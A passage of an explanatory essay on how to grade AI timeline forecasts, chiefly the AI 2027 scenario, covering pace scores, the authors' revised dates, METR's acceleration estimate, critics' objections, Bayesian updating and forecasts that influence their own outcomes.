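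The team could then turn this pace into dates. The scenario starts in April 2025 and reaches full automation of coding 1.75 years later, at the beginning of 2027. At 65% of the pace, the same progress would take 1.75/0.65, or about 2.7 years, which moves full automation of coding to late 2027. Superintelligence moves from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff delayed the two dates further, to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

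The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the scenario's 85%. The length of coding tasks grew at 1.04 times the pace in the team's 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace in the graph it had published, which contained an error.

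The estimate of how much AI speeds up software research scored badly because the AI Futures Project later lowered its figure for the starting point. The team told a reader that a later experiment had persuaded it that it had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. Suppose the scenario starts at 1.3 times normal speed and the team now thinks the true figure was 1.1. If AI then raises the speed to 1.3, the measured progress from the scenario's starting figure is zero.

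The team also judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace, such as that of AI agents as useful but unreliable. It admitted that its account of how companies train models was an easy prediction because it was already true in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading American company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the team put the real lead at two months at most.

### From 65% to "5 months ahead"

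In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Some of the increase may come from their dropping old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, one of which, SWE-bench, had been a clear miss. Progress may also have sped up, but separating the two effects would require grading the same predictions each time. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which they recorded as a plain miss because it had apparently not happened.

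The authors' expectations changed more than the grades did. The table shows Kokotajlo's median dates. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human software engineers. The standard for a "superhuman AI researcher" is higher, because the company would have to prefer it to the world's best human research team working without AI.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
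|---|---|---|
| Start of writing | The scenario's overall timeline | Similar to the scenario's |
| April 2025 | AI of the scenario's kind | 2028 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Lifland describes the similarity at the start of writing in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the move to mid-2028. Lifland changed his mind even more. At the start of 2026 his median for full coding automation was in the early 2030s, and by November he too expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Since August, the forecasts have also been conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

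The November change came mainly from a report by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which would put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

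Outsiders can't easily check the estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence from their report as commercially sensitive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks people should have made many of these revisions months earlier, based on what the companies had already said. If he is right, they were slow to use the evidence, and a reader could have predicted which way their forecasts would move.

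Other data point the opposite way. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal figures from Google and OpenAI on real research work. AI succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards. He calculates that *AI 2027* overstated the length of tasks AI could complete at that success rate more than a hundredfold. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

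Naam's comparison doesn't quite show a failed prediction, because the scenario's chart used benchmark tasks, with the stated caveat that real work might be much harder. Both findings could also be true, since an AI that handles thousands of short tasks might speed up research considerably without being able to work alone for a day. But the scenario appears five months ahead on one measure and far behind on another, so any single figure for its pace depends heavily on which measures are included.

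### What a pace score can test

A pace score estimates how quickly events are moving through the scenario, assuming that they are following it. If events lag, the method moves the scenario's later dates back. The scenario can be rejected only at the third step, where the team decides whether events are following a different course. The published method gives no rule for that decision, so the team could treat the absence of a Chinese national project either as a wrong detail or as a sign that the scenario has failed.

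The most important part of the scenario, the rapid takeoff, also remains untested. *AI 2027* predicted growing revenue and better coding agents for 2025, but people who expect AI to change the economy slowly could have predicted them too. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to a rapid takeoff like the one in the story. She thinks 2025's events had an 80% chance if that takeoff is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't. Her new probability is 0.2 × 80% / (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 60%), or 25%, so even a close match with the year's events adds only five percentage points.

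Some of the claims in *AI 2027* may be impossible to grade. The story's two endings depend on whether a model is aligned, meaning that it really has the aims its developers intended. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can yet measure alignment the way they can measure a model's benchmark scores.

The team also chose the predictions, the measures and the averaging method, and then graded itself. To its credit, it published a spreadsheet of its judgements and, in the first grading, preferred an average that made the scenario look slower. Independent graders who fixed their rules in advance would still be more convincing. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) comes closer to this for another well-known forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay predicting AGI by 2027. An outside grader judged three of the essay's main predictions on track,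 one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade, and stated what evidence would reverse each verdict.

A better test of *AI 2027* would compare it with rival forecasts. Before the year begins, the *AI 2027* team and someone who expects slow progress would each give probabilities for the same dated events, and a simple extension of current trends would provide a third set. The logarithmic score would then show which forecast had given the highest probability to what actually happened.

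### One history

The future happens only once, so no outcome can prove a probability wrong unless the forecaster said 0% or 100%. An event with a 2.3% chance sometimes happens. But one outcome can be evidence for one forecast over another. Someone who trusted the tournament's experts and superforecasters equally before the Olympiad result should afterwards favour the experts' figure by 3.7 to 1, and further results would raise or lower those odds.

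We can also check how a forecaster revises her probabilities before anyone knows the outcome. If her first probability is *p* and she revises it sensibly, the squares of her later changes should add up to no more than *p*(1 − *p*) on average. For a first probability of 15%, the limit is 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13. A forecaster who moves from 15% to 50%, back to 15% and up to 50% again reaches 3 × 0.35², or about 0.37. Striking news can justify this once, but if it happens on most of her questions, she is overreacting to news.

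Passing such a test doesn't make a forecast accurate, because a forecaster can be consistent and badly informed. The test is still useful for a forecast about an event in 2040, because the outcome won't be known for another fourteen years.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast meant as a warning may prove wrong because people acted on it. *AI 2027* influenced investors and governments, and the November update goes further by calling for a pause in the development it predicts. If governments impose a pause and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, an ordinary score would count the forecast as a failure.

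Sometimes a forecaster can allow for her own influence. Suppose a catastrophe has a 30% chance if she publishes nothing, and every 10 percentage points in her published figure frighten people into reducing the chance by 5 points. Publishing 30% would lower the chance to 15% and make her forecast wrong, whereas publishing 20% would lower it to 20%, matching her forecast. In practice, nobody knows the size of the reaction that precisely. Forecasters who only want a fair test can give their figures to a third party in secret and reveal them later, but then their forecasts can't warn anyone while they remain secret.

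Conditional forecasts, like the earlier pair of 16% without a binding slowdown and 6% with one, are more practical because organisers can score only the forecast whose condition is met. The assumption of no deliberate slowdown works the same way, provided a slowdown is defined beforehand. Otherwise, a two-month pause at one company could be used to excuse almost any failed forecast.

### From near events to distant ones

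In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) identify two obstacles to using forecasting tournaments for such risks: feedback on accuracy arrives slowly, and good short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes are hard to find. The persuasion tournament's results support this, as the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

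The most accurate short-term forecasters didn't lean towards either high or low estimates of risk, so readers can't settle the dispute by adopting that group's views. These forecasters may still be better at long-term forecasting, but nobody can measure that yet. With only 38 questions and small differences in accuracy, the analysis might also have missed a weak relationship between accuracy and risk estimates. In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI also found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later.

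People who expect a quick takeoff and people who expect a slow future often agree about next year's benchmarks but disagree about what follows from them. A useful early indicator has to be one they disagree about. If an indicator has a 60% chance of appearing by 2027 in a quick takeoff and a 10% chance in a slow future, seeing it would raise a 20% credence in the takeoff to 0.2 × 60% / (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%), or 60%. Not seeing it by then would lower the credence to 10%. AI's measured contribution to the speed of research could be such an indicator if companies published enough data for outsiders to verify it.

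The tournament's next group of questions closes in 2030 and will test forecasts made eight years ahead. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.
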